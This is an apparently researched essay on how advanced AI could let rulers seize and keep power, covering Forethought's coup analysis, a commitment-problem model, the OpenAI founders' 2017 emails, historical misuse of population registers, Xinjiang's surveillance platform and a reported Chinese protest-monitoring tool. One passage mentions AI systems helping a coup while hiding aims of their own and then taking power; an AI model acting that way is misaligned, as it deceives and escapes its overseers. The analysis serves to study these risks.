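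A ruler could also use loyal AI without a coup. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI workers would let them enforce minor laws against every opponent, or watch far more people. In the face-matching example, an AI reviewer loyal to the mayor would pass on the names of demonstrators, which the officer who reviewed the matches could have refused to do.

Forethought says all of this would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The AI would have to surpass the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and be cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Forethought estimates that if such systems were as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to have given AI important roles. Forethought acknowledges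 wide disagreement about whether and when AI will get this far, though many researchers and industry leaders considered it plausible within five or ten years. Because the baseline is fixed at April 2025, the condition becomes less reassuring as models improve.

### How long such a ruler could stay

A dictator ordinarily has to keep paying and watching the people around them, any of whom might seize power, and eventually dies. Forethought argues that AI would ease these problems. The ruler could use AI systems to replace striking workers, and later even the allies who helped with the coup. Forethought says such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely, because the systems could also keep preserving and pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future.

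Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, has become very hard to reverse. A long reign is not necessarily lock-in, because people may still have ways to end it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two strict conditions for the most extreme case, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of their civilisation, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. The second condition is much harder to establish because it is a claim about all later attempts to regain that influence.

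Pressure from abroad could still bring the ruler down, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to think foreign rivals might fall behind. If growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when every country follows the same path. Suppose one country's output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, while a rival does the same one year later. The leader's output is twice the rival's after one year, four times after two years and eight times after three. If output instead doubled every year, as in ordinary exponential growth, the leader's would stay at twice the rival's. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI making growth accelerate for years, which many people doubt will happen.

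### Why a promise to step down might not hold

Suppose that a ruler takes emergency powers in a crisis, uses AI to run much of the state and promises to return power to parliament in five years. When the date arrives, the ruler can keep the promise or break it. Let *B* be what the ruler would gain by successfully staying on. Let *p* be the chance that soldiers, officials and workers would force the ruler out after a broken promise, and let *C* be what the ruler would then lose, such as freedom or a fortune. Both *B* and *C* are measured against leaving peacefully. A ruler who cares about nothing else will keep the promise if

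*p* × *C* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *B*

The left side is the expected loss from breaking the promise and the right side is the expected gain. For example, let *B* be 10 and *C* be 30. If there is a 50 per cent chance that people will force the ruler out, the expected loss is 15 and the expected gain is 5, so the ruler leaves. If automation has reduced that chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 3 and the expected gain is 9, so the ruler stays. The two sides are equal when the chance is 25 per cent.

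Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The ruler may have been sincere at the start, but what matters is the value of *p* when the promise falls due, and the ruler may decide before then how many soldiers and officials to replace. People deciding whether to grant the emergency powers should therefore ask who will still be able to refuse orders in five years. A harsher legal penalty for overstaying would raise *C*, but it has no effect once *p* reaches zero, because nobody can impose it.

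The inequality leaves out conscience. A ruler who places enough value on keeping a promise will leave even if nobody could force them out. But the public must then rely on the ruler's character alone, and judge it in advance, when anyone who wants the powers has every reason to seem trustworthy. The inequality also suggests a second way to get rulers to leave, which is to reduce *B*. A ruler who expects prison after leaving office will hold on harder than one who expects a pension, which is one reason outgoing dictators often bargain for immunity.

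### Leaders who gave up power

Some leaders have given up power they could probably have kept for longer. George Washington resigned his military command in 1783 and later declined to seek a third term as president, even though no law limited him to two. Nelson Mandela left the South African presidency in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed him another. But both men governed through people who could have refused to follow them, so nobody can tell how restrained they would have been without that check.

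Chile is more informative because Augusto Pinochet, who came to power in the 1973 coup, plainly wanted to stay. In October 1988 he lost a plebiscite on extending his rule. That night the commander of the air force, a member of the ruling junta, told reporters that the opposition had won, before the government had admitted it. Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990, after about 17 years of dictatorship, but he remained head of the army until 1998, so he lost much less by leaving. In the inequality, *p* was too high for him to ignore, and the army post reduced *B*. An air force of singularly loyal machines would not have had a commander who could concede defeat on the ruler's behalf.

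A few famous cases are not enough to establish how often leaders step down. A useful count would include every leader who reached a term limit and record who tried to stay and who succeeded. But those leaders all needed soldiers, officials and workers, so the count would probably overstate how often a ruler with an automated state would step down.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, argued about the same kind of promise. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes as better-than-human AI. They were negotiating over a new for-profit company that would pay for the computers they thought they needed. Elon Musk, a co-founder who was paying many of the bills, wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares.

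OpenAI (2024) published the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. On September 13, 2017, Musk wrote that he would have control at the start but that "this will change quickly". He proposed that his class of shares appoint four directors and the three other founders fill three seats. The board would then grow to 12 people or more. With 16 members, he would have 25 per cent of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

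This promise was weak because adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the expansion that was supposed to dilute his control. The three other founders could also have blocked it, but that would have left him in control.

A week later two of those founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how important it was to him. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would keep "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

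They also rejected Musk's suggestion that their ability to leave was their greatest power, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. This is the commitment problem again, since they expected their threat to leave to become useless around the time they might need it. In the same email, they also told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments and did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

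The email is almost certainly genuine. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* transcribes it from a document in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the passages about control match the ones that OpenAI published. Its meaning is more contentious, because OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and chose which emails to put on its website. Musk's side argues that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", a claim that OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes and disputes. People who are bargaining over shares and titles may also exaggerate their fears, and nobody in 2017 had an AGI to give up. The emails are therefore weak evidence of what Musk would have done, but better evidence that people who knew him well and nearly accepted his terms would not rely on his stated intentions when so much was at stake.

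### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence over the state a little at a time, without anyone seizing power. When a ruler promises to return power, people can at least check on the promised date whether he has done so, but a gradual loss has no such date.

When a government hands much of its administration, security and justice to AI systems, they may do the work better than people did, but citizens find its decisions harder to understand or criticise. Citizens can question a human official and hold them accountable, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review may depend on more AI. The government's incentives also shift. A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, tends to become less responsive to its citizens.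 Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in a state that no longer needs people to carry out its core functions. Forethought makes a related point about governments that could raise most of their revenue by taxing AI projects.

The oil analogy is useful, but it doesn't establish that the same thing must happen with AI. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a lot may depend on whether strong institutions are in place before the money arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly does not treat dependence on AI as necessarily leading to disempowerment. But it warns that people could lose any effective influence while keeping their formal authority and even their prosperity. Such a country would still hold elections, but their results would no longer change much.

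*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The criticism is fair, because courts could strike down automated decisions, unions could strike, and voters could elect a party that promised to bring back human officials. The strongest reply is that each step may look too small to be worth fighting, as with function creep, and that strikes are much less effective once the strikers' work is no longer needed. People could interrupt the process, but only while they still had some leverage.

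### Reasons to doubt the argument

Rival AI systems might keep would-be rulers in check. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same AI capabilities, and for that reason it recommends sharing capabilities among several parties. But it expects them to be concentrated, partly because training is expensive. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Trusilo and Danks, by contrast, expected even military-grade models to spread widely within a few years.

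Both could be right, because capabilities can spread quickly while the newest ones stay in a few hands. A lead of a few months is a modest advantage when models improve slowly, but could be a huge one if AI is speeding up its own development. Citizens with a copy of the model are still at a disadvantage against a government that also has the cameras, robots and data centres. Rivalry between states may also do little for the people inside them, since two governments could stop each other from conquering the world while both remained in power at home indefinitely.

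People may also be harder to replace than the theory assumes. Soldiers, electricians and nurses do physical work, and building robots that could match people at all of it would take significant technological progress. But Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It adds that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army.

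That answer works better for seizing power than for keeping it. A few battalions of loyal robots might be enough to hold a capital for a week. To rule for decades without depending on anyone, a ruler would also have to automate the power stations, the chip factories and the repair of the robots. Until then, large numbers of workers could still make trouble, and *p* would stay above zero. The claim about indefinite rule deserves less confidence than the claim about coups because it requires a much more automated economy.

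*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view from Forethought and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that such states control people through threats, but nobody can threaten an autonomous AI system into confession or compliance. It also argues that these states would have more redundant and disaffected citizens as AI took over jobs. The point about control is plausible, but a ruler's loss of control over AI would not necessarily return any power to the public. Forethought considers the possibility that AI systems help with a coup while hiding aims of their own, and then take power themselves. Disaffected citizens would endanger the regime only if they could still hurt it, and losing their jobs would take away one of their main ways of doing so.

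Someone who accepts the whole argument might conclude, alarmingly, that if a rival is about to seize permanent power, they should seize it first. The 2017 emails contain traces of this reasoning. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman shared the worry. That July, Musk also forwarded an article about China's AI plans and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

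Sutskever and Brockman replied that it made no sense to answer the danger of one dictator with a structure that allowed another, "especially given that we can create some other structure that avoids this possibility". This reply works if such a structure exists. If there were only two possible rulers and no time to build anything else, it would be hard to deny that people should prefer the better one. But anyone who claims to be in that position stands to gain from the claim, like a vendor who says the customer would have bought elsewhere. The rival can also make the same claim, so each side's preparations give the other more reason to be afraid. A promise to hand the power back after the emergency would also face the commitment problem.

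Forethought is more hopeful about the same uncertainty. It argues that while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have an interest in rules that stop everyone from doing so. It also suspects that many leaders are opportunists, who would take power given the chance but would not work hard to create that chance. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might well remove many of them.

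### What experts fear

Surveys can measure how worried experts are about AI-based repression, but that is a separate question from whether the rulers responsible would ever step down, and experts have no record of such rulers to learn from. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, in which 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 86 per cent for false information such as deepfakes and 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion.

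AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest edition of the survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a range of 69 to 72 per cent for three scenarios together, including authoritarian control. The level of concern had therefore changed little in a year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) also reports that only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations were answered, down from the 15 per cent that AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives for 2023. AI Impacts drew its sample from venues where the leading AI companies now publish less, so researchers at those companies were probably underrepresented.

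The wording of the question limits what these figures mean. Grace and colleagues point out that people might worry about a scenario because it would be especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons. Someone thinking of police cameras in use today and someone thinking of a permanent dictatorship would have given the same answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and regretted it, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said the scenarios did not make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when.

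When researchers had to name their greatest worry in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent named misuse, and only 3 per cent named the threat of out-of-control AI to human existence. The first two categories are not specific to governments. These results give a different impression from those of AI Impacts, but the two are compatible because a person can find many things very concerning and still have only one greatest worry.

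In late 2025, groups at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three anonymous rounds, showing them their peers' reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 23.5 per cent of the experts put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, as they did for four other risks. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so predicting one is very different from predicting permanent rule.

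For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers' most common concerns were the concentration of power and AI-driven progress accelerating out of public view, which is close to what Forethought means by exclusive access. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The sample is too small to establish how common any of these views is, but it does show that some people inside the companies that would hold the power shared the worry. The researchers disagreed about the remedy, and some explained why particular precautions might be worse than the problem.

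## Historical cases of records that passed to hostile rulers

Rulers have inherited card indexes, censuses and fingerprint databases that officials had usually built for ordinary reasons, such as running town halls or paying wages. Nobody has yet inherited a state run by AI, so how later holders used these records is the most direct evidence on whether a designer can foresee misuse.

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population data in a major human rights abuse, or tried to expand a data system when such use was highly likely. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust. The paper distinguishes records that identify individuals from counts for very small areas, such as a village or a city block. A count for one block can be enough for someone planning arrests to act on, while national totals are of little use for that purpose.

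### The Dutch population registers

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who ran the Dutch statistics office, reported rapid progress on a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He wanted it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. The register recorded everyone's current address and religion.

Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and of Roma. The list of Jews came from a new registration, not directly from the old files. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and that hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Clerks copied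 the answers onto cards in the population register, and Lentz's office used the forms to compile a separate catalogue of Jews. One copy went to the German agency that chose whom to deport. The trains to the death camps began in July 1942.

The occupiers could therefore build on the old register, which had trained clerks, current addresses and identity cards that were hard to forge, but they still had to ask people about their grandparents.

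On March 27, 1943, members of the Dutch resistance dressed as policemen entered the Amsterdam population registry, overpowered the guards and set off explosives among the cards. They destroyed only part of the collection, and the Germans executed twelve of them that summer. By the time of the attack, deportations had been running for eight months, and German agencies already had their own copy of the catalogue, as well as lists they had ordered from town halls. After the war, the Dutch government told municipalities to send in every card marked "J" for destruction, but many town halls had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police. Croes later used those copies to work out who had survived.

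About 74 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 38 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, according to the Anne Frank House. Many historians have attributed part of the difference to the Dutch register. In support, Seltzer and Anderson note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that refugees had avoided registration. Croes's later figures weaken that argument. Outside Amsterdam, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, and in Amsterdam their advantage may have come from the German Jews who sat on the city's Jewish Council.

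Belgium and France also registered their Jews. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, describes how Belgian municipalities kept a dedicated register, with Antwerp hiring forty temporary staff for the work, and how a police department in Paris constantly updated its own. Because all three countries had lists, comparing them can't show what would have happened without one.

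### The US census

The 1940 US census asked about race for statistical purposes. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of a series of special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave West Coast military authorities counts for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. It later supplied maps showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived on each block, and sent one of its most senior technical staff to San Francisco to help with the internment. The government confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

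The law protected individual answers but not block counts, which contain no names. However, soldiers who know that nine people of Japanese ancestry live on a block can find them by going door to door.

In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Seltzer and Anderson published documents showing this in 2007, after writing in 2001 that no definitive evidence had emerged of the bureau releasing names. The disclosure was legal because Congress had set aside the confidentiality rule in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. Before the bill reached Congress, the bureau's director had already indicated that he was willing to ignore the rule.

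In this case, the same bureau changed its aim under the same president, without a conquest or election, much as the police chief did in the face-matching example. The main safeguard was a confidentiality law, which the government that wanted the data was able to suspend.

Seltzer and Anderson found that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism mattered more than ideology, patriotism and fear in the twentieth-century cases they studied. Several of the people responsible were respected statisticians who saw a chance to build a better register. The finding is based on only a few men, but it suggests that designers can't assume a system's own staff will protect it from misuse.

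### Rwanda and Afghanistan

In the 1930s Rwanda's Belgian colonial administration registered people as "Hutu" or "Tutsi" in order to favour the Tutsi. Registration made these categories much more rigid than they had been. Rwanda kept the system after independence, and by 1994 local offices were compiling annual lists of residents by ethnicity. The organisers of the genocide used information from the system to plan killings. Seltzer and Anderson considered this use established, though nobody had yet worked out the register's role in detail.

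The Afghan systems were newer and recorded more about each person. Western governments helped build digital identity and payroll databases for the Afghan state, partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. This required linking each person's biometric data to a job. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, these systems held iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. Because irises can't be changed, a former policeman could still be identified after throwing away his identity card.

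Human Rights Watch concluded in 2022 that the Taliban controlled these systems, could use them to find opponents and may already have done so in some cases. The evidence that the Taliban used the systems is weaker than the evidence that they controlled them. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* points out that having the equipment, or trying to search with it, does not show that the Taliban could access the data. They could also have learned who had worked for the old government from neighbours or paper files.

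Fear of the databases did harm either way. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reports that tens of thousands of people, including judges, police and activists, were still in hiding a year later, afraid of being tracked through them. One woman had not stayed anywhere for more than two weeks.

### American tax and health records after an election

In the United States, new leaders inherited administrative records through an ordinary election. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Many of them are in the country illegally, so the number works as a rough marker of immigration status, though nobody designed it as one. For decades, the IRS encouraged people without legal status to file returns on the understanding that the tax code kept their information confidential.

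In April 2025, less than three months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Treasury agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could ask the IRS for people's addresses. The government relied on the tax code's exception for criminal investigations, since remaining in the country after a final removal order can be a crime. In May, Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington declined to block the agreement because its written terms stayed within that exception. ICE then asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it about 47,000 addresses. In November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the same court halted the sharing after finding that the IRS had probably violated the tax code's conditions for it.

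In June 2025 the health department also gave immigration officials data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It said this would help ensure that only eligible people received benefits. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, temporarily barred the use of their data for immigration enforcement. In December he ruled that from January 2026 officials could have basic details such as addresses and immigration status, because a statute plainly allowed it, but not medical information.

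These transfers resemble the wartime cases in mechanism but are less grave. An elected government was enforcing immigration laws that Congress had passed, and its supporters see no reason why one agency should ignore information that another has. Critics reply that people gave the information in return for assurances that no longer hold, and that others may now avoid paying tax or seeing a doctor.

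The rulings show that legal limits can slow a lawful successor, although they did not do so at the Census Bureau in 1942. But the judges were interpreting existing statutes, which Congress can change. An agency that loses in court may also be able to buy similar data from a commercial broker.

### The missing cases

This section includes these cases because somebody used the records, or might have used them, against the people in them. The cases are good evidence that such misuse can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. Many countries keep continuous population registers, and most have never used them to round anyone up. The worked example about the city's face matcher assumed a 2 per cent yearly chance of a hostile holder. A list of famous cases can't be used to estimate that chance, which would require a count of all registers, including the ones nothing happened to.

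Seltzer and Anderson did not attempt such a count, and they warn that their twentieth-century cases are not necessarily representative. They also name more than a dozen other places where misuse might have occurred, but expect that research would find no misuse in many of them.

The famous cases are also a poor guide to how much good records help a hostile ruler, because persecutors have often managed without them. In the Baltic states, Belarus and Ukraine, German killing units and local helpers murdered most of their victims in mass shootings near the victims' homes, often without a register.

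Rulers can also replace a missing list. Tammes recounts that Italian forces destroyed their lists of Jews when they withdrew from Athens in 1943, and the Jewish community's leaders then refused to supply a new one. The Germans instead ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deported Jews from the city the following March. In Denmark, the Jewish community moved its papers to public archives, and two German attempts to seize names and addresses yielded little. Someone then leaked the plan for the arrests, and resistance groups took about 7,200 of Denmark's 8,000 Jews to Sweden by boat. The lack of a list probably helped in Denmark, but so did the warning and having a neutral country nearby.

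### Did better records make persecution more complete?

Tammes tested the theory that records were essential to the killing by sorting 21 countries and territories under Nazi control or influence into three groups: those that registered Jews before deporting or killing them, those that did so only partly or later, and those that did not register them. Death rates were 90 per cent or more in all the unregistered places except Denmark, though they should have been low if the theory were right. Among places that registered Jews first, the rate ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in the Greek town of Kavala. On average, the death rate was 10.6 percentage points higher with each step towards less registration, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.196).

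This is strong evidence that the Nazis could have carried out the murders without registration, but much weaker evidence that registration made no difference. With only 21 places, the margin of error on that 10.6 is roughly 16 points either way, so the data would also fit a moderate harmful effect. The comparison is also confounded, because the Nazis moved more cautiously in north-western Europe and registered people there first, while in the east they began with shootings. Registration may have increased deaths wherever it took place and still appear harmless in the averages, because the worst violence happened in places without it.

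Studying a single country avoids some of this. Tammes also compared Dutch municipalities and again found no significant effect. Croes used lists from 306 municipalities and found that 12 per cent of the Jews in Winschoten survived, 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 52 per cent in Enschede and 64 per cent in Tilburg. Registration was nearly complete and uniform across the country, so it can't account for these gaps. In the larger municipalities, survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding matters more than historians have recognised. Roughly similar numbers of Jews hid in the Netherlands and Belgium, but at least 12,000 were caught in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium.

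Registration was the same everywhere, so it can't explain why survival differed between Tilburg and Winschoten, but it could still have lowered survival in both. Croes therefore goes too far in concluding from the local variation that registration can't explain the low national survival rate. Many Amsterdam Jews ignored the order to report for transport, and the Germans then had to look for them at home. An address file is useful for that, but much less useful once a family has gone into hiding elsewhere.

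Heldring (2025), in *The Cost of State-Building*, finds that effective local government, a broader factor than records, had a clear effect on how many Jews were deported from German towns. Prussia had built unusually effective local government before it unified Germany in 1871, and the difference between formerly Prussian towns and others persisted. Heldring compares municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old Prussian border, assuming that places so close together were otherwise alike. For a given Jewish population in 1939, the formerly Prussian ones deported 36 per cent more people.

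The result also holds when comparing stops on the same deportation train, so differences in the trains or their crews don't explain it. Local hatred doesn't seem to explain it either, since formerly Prussian towns did not have more anti-Semitic attacks by party thugs before 1933, which did not involve local government, than other towns did. Formerly Prussian towns were better at administration, including collecting taxes and rubbish, both before and after the Nazis took power.

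Heldring's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, measures trained staff, specialised offices and good files together, so nobody can tell how much of the 36 per cent is due to the files. The files plausibly account for some of it. In Leipzig, city officials went through the deportation list, adding names they thought were missing and removing people they thought had died. Boberg (2023) makes a stronger claim for the records, arguing in a thesis that a national card index introduced in 1939 was essential to identifying German Jews. Other historians dispute how far the authorities used that year's census for the same purpose.

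The findings of Tammes and Heldring are compatible. Heldring compares towns under one regime that deported people through ordinary offices, and finds that more efficient offices deported more people. Tammes includes places where the killers did not depend on offices. Good records probably help a ruler most when the ruler works through the civil service, as a modern government would usually want to do. Heldring also finds that efficient offices increased deportations mainly in towns where more people had voted for the Nazis.

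### From card indexes to AI

This history applies most directly to AI systems that store identity data searchable by category, including the city's face matcher and any system that links a face or a name to an address. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from their census and register, an early case of data minimisation. Removing data has drawbacks, because minority groups often want to appear in official statistics and prosecutors have used population data to prove atrocities. It also works only if designers can guess which facts will become dangerous, and some regimes have persecuted city-dwellers or anyone who could read.

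AI makes it harder to predict how records could be misused. The occupiers of the Netherlands had to ask people about their grandparents, but a model can estimate someone's religion or politics from names, photographs and friendships, though often wrongly. Leaving a field out of a database may therefore protect people less than leaving it out of paper records did. Searching also takes far less time and labour than it did for the Dutch catalogue, which took months to compile even with 25 extra typists.

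None of the older cases involved automated judgment, and a card index can't refuse a request, so they don't show whether a model trained to refuse would make any difference. People decided whom to arrest, and some of them chose not to make arrests. In the province of Utrecht, where a loosely supervised branch of the city's detective force did most of the hunting for hidden Jews, the detectives left many of them unharmed, sometimes without taking money in return. About half of the province's Jews survived, nearly twice the national rate.

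## Field reports and statistical studies of AI in population control

The detectives in Utrecht could spare people because nobody supervised them closely. Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, have less freedom to do so, because the software that assigns them households to investigate also scores how well they carry out such tasks, and their supervisors can check their progress. The software is part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the best-documented case of a government using software to sort a whole population by how suspicious each person seems.

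### How the Xinjiang platform works

In late 2016 the Chinese government stepped up its repression of the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in "political education" camps. To learn how officials chose whom to investigate, Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connects them to the central system that sends their instructions, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the system's servers. They could see the app's instructions on what officials should record and do, but the central system remained "largely a black box".

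The process begins with collecting data about everyone in the region. Checkpoints and cameras, some with facial recognition, report where people and vehicles go, and other devices pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also receives data on electricity use, petrol stations and parcels. Officials collect the rest on home visits, asking for details ranging from blood type to car colour. The platform links each item to the person's national identity number.

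The platform then uses rules to flag behaviour that departs from what the authorities consider normal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than usual, or leaving the area where one is registered without police permission. The app also lists 36 types of person for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who enthusiastically collect money for mosques, people who have given up their smartphones, and people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door.

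After flagging someone, the central system can send an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their relatives, and may have to check for any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which people use to get round censorship. The officer then records on a form whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Some forms also have fields for the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of relatives and contacts, so one visit can identify several more people to investigate.

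The platform generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Others face house arrest or are barred from leaving their district or the country. Some checkpoints receive real-time warnings about wanted people.

The app can't show how often a flag led to detention, but a leaked police bulletin gives figures for one week in June 2017. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in November 2019. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of the people flagged were detained.

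Some of the app's parts came from ordinary commercial products. It used a map function from the Chinese technology company Baidu to plan routes for police, and a face matcher from Face++ to compare people with their identity photographs. Restricting the map function would have achieved very little, since it is easy to replace. DNA sequencing machines are harder to replace, and the American firm Thermo Fisher said in February 2019 that it would stop selling them to the Xinjiang police. By then, the authorities had been collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65.

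### Simple rules and false alarms

Chinese officials have claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work by simple if-then rules, such as sending an officer to investigate when the driver of a car is not its registered owner. It could not establish how far the central system used more advanced analysis. The platform may not have exchanged data with similar systems elsewhere in China. Officers looking for a missing person could report that the person had left Xinjiang, which a connected system would presumably have already shown.

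The work was also exhausting. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Falling short was risky, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal during the campaign.

Even a far more accurate system would have produced mostly false alarms. Suppose 13,000 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, an invented figure that is probably much too high. A test that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 12,900 plotters and 129,900 innocent people, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

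This would be a serious failure in a system for catching terrorists, but it matters less to a government that wants obedience. Former residents told Human Rights Watch that they did not know which apps or websites were forbidden, and many avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. Unpredictable punishment can make people more cautious than a clear rule would, but it also makes it harder for the government to learn what they think.

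These findings, which describe a November 2017 version of the app, are strong evidence of what officials recorded and whom they looked for, but weaker evidence of how much difference the software made. The same campaign put police stations on street corners and sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and nobody can rerun it without the software to compare the results.

### Language models in surveillance and harassment

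If-then rules are good at checking a driver against a vehicle register but bad at deciding whether a message calls for a demonstration or only mentions one. Language models can make that judgment on millions of messages. Much of the public evidence that Chinese operators use language models for political surveillance comes from OpenAI, which can examine what people type into ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned in February. Their users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims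 that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often referenced a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and did not use OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could therefore ban the accounts from using ChatGPT for programming help, but it could not shut down the tool. OpenAI also could not tell whether anyone had used the tool or whether the sales pitches were true.

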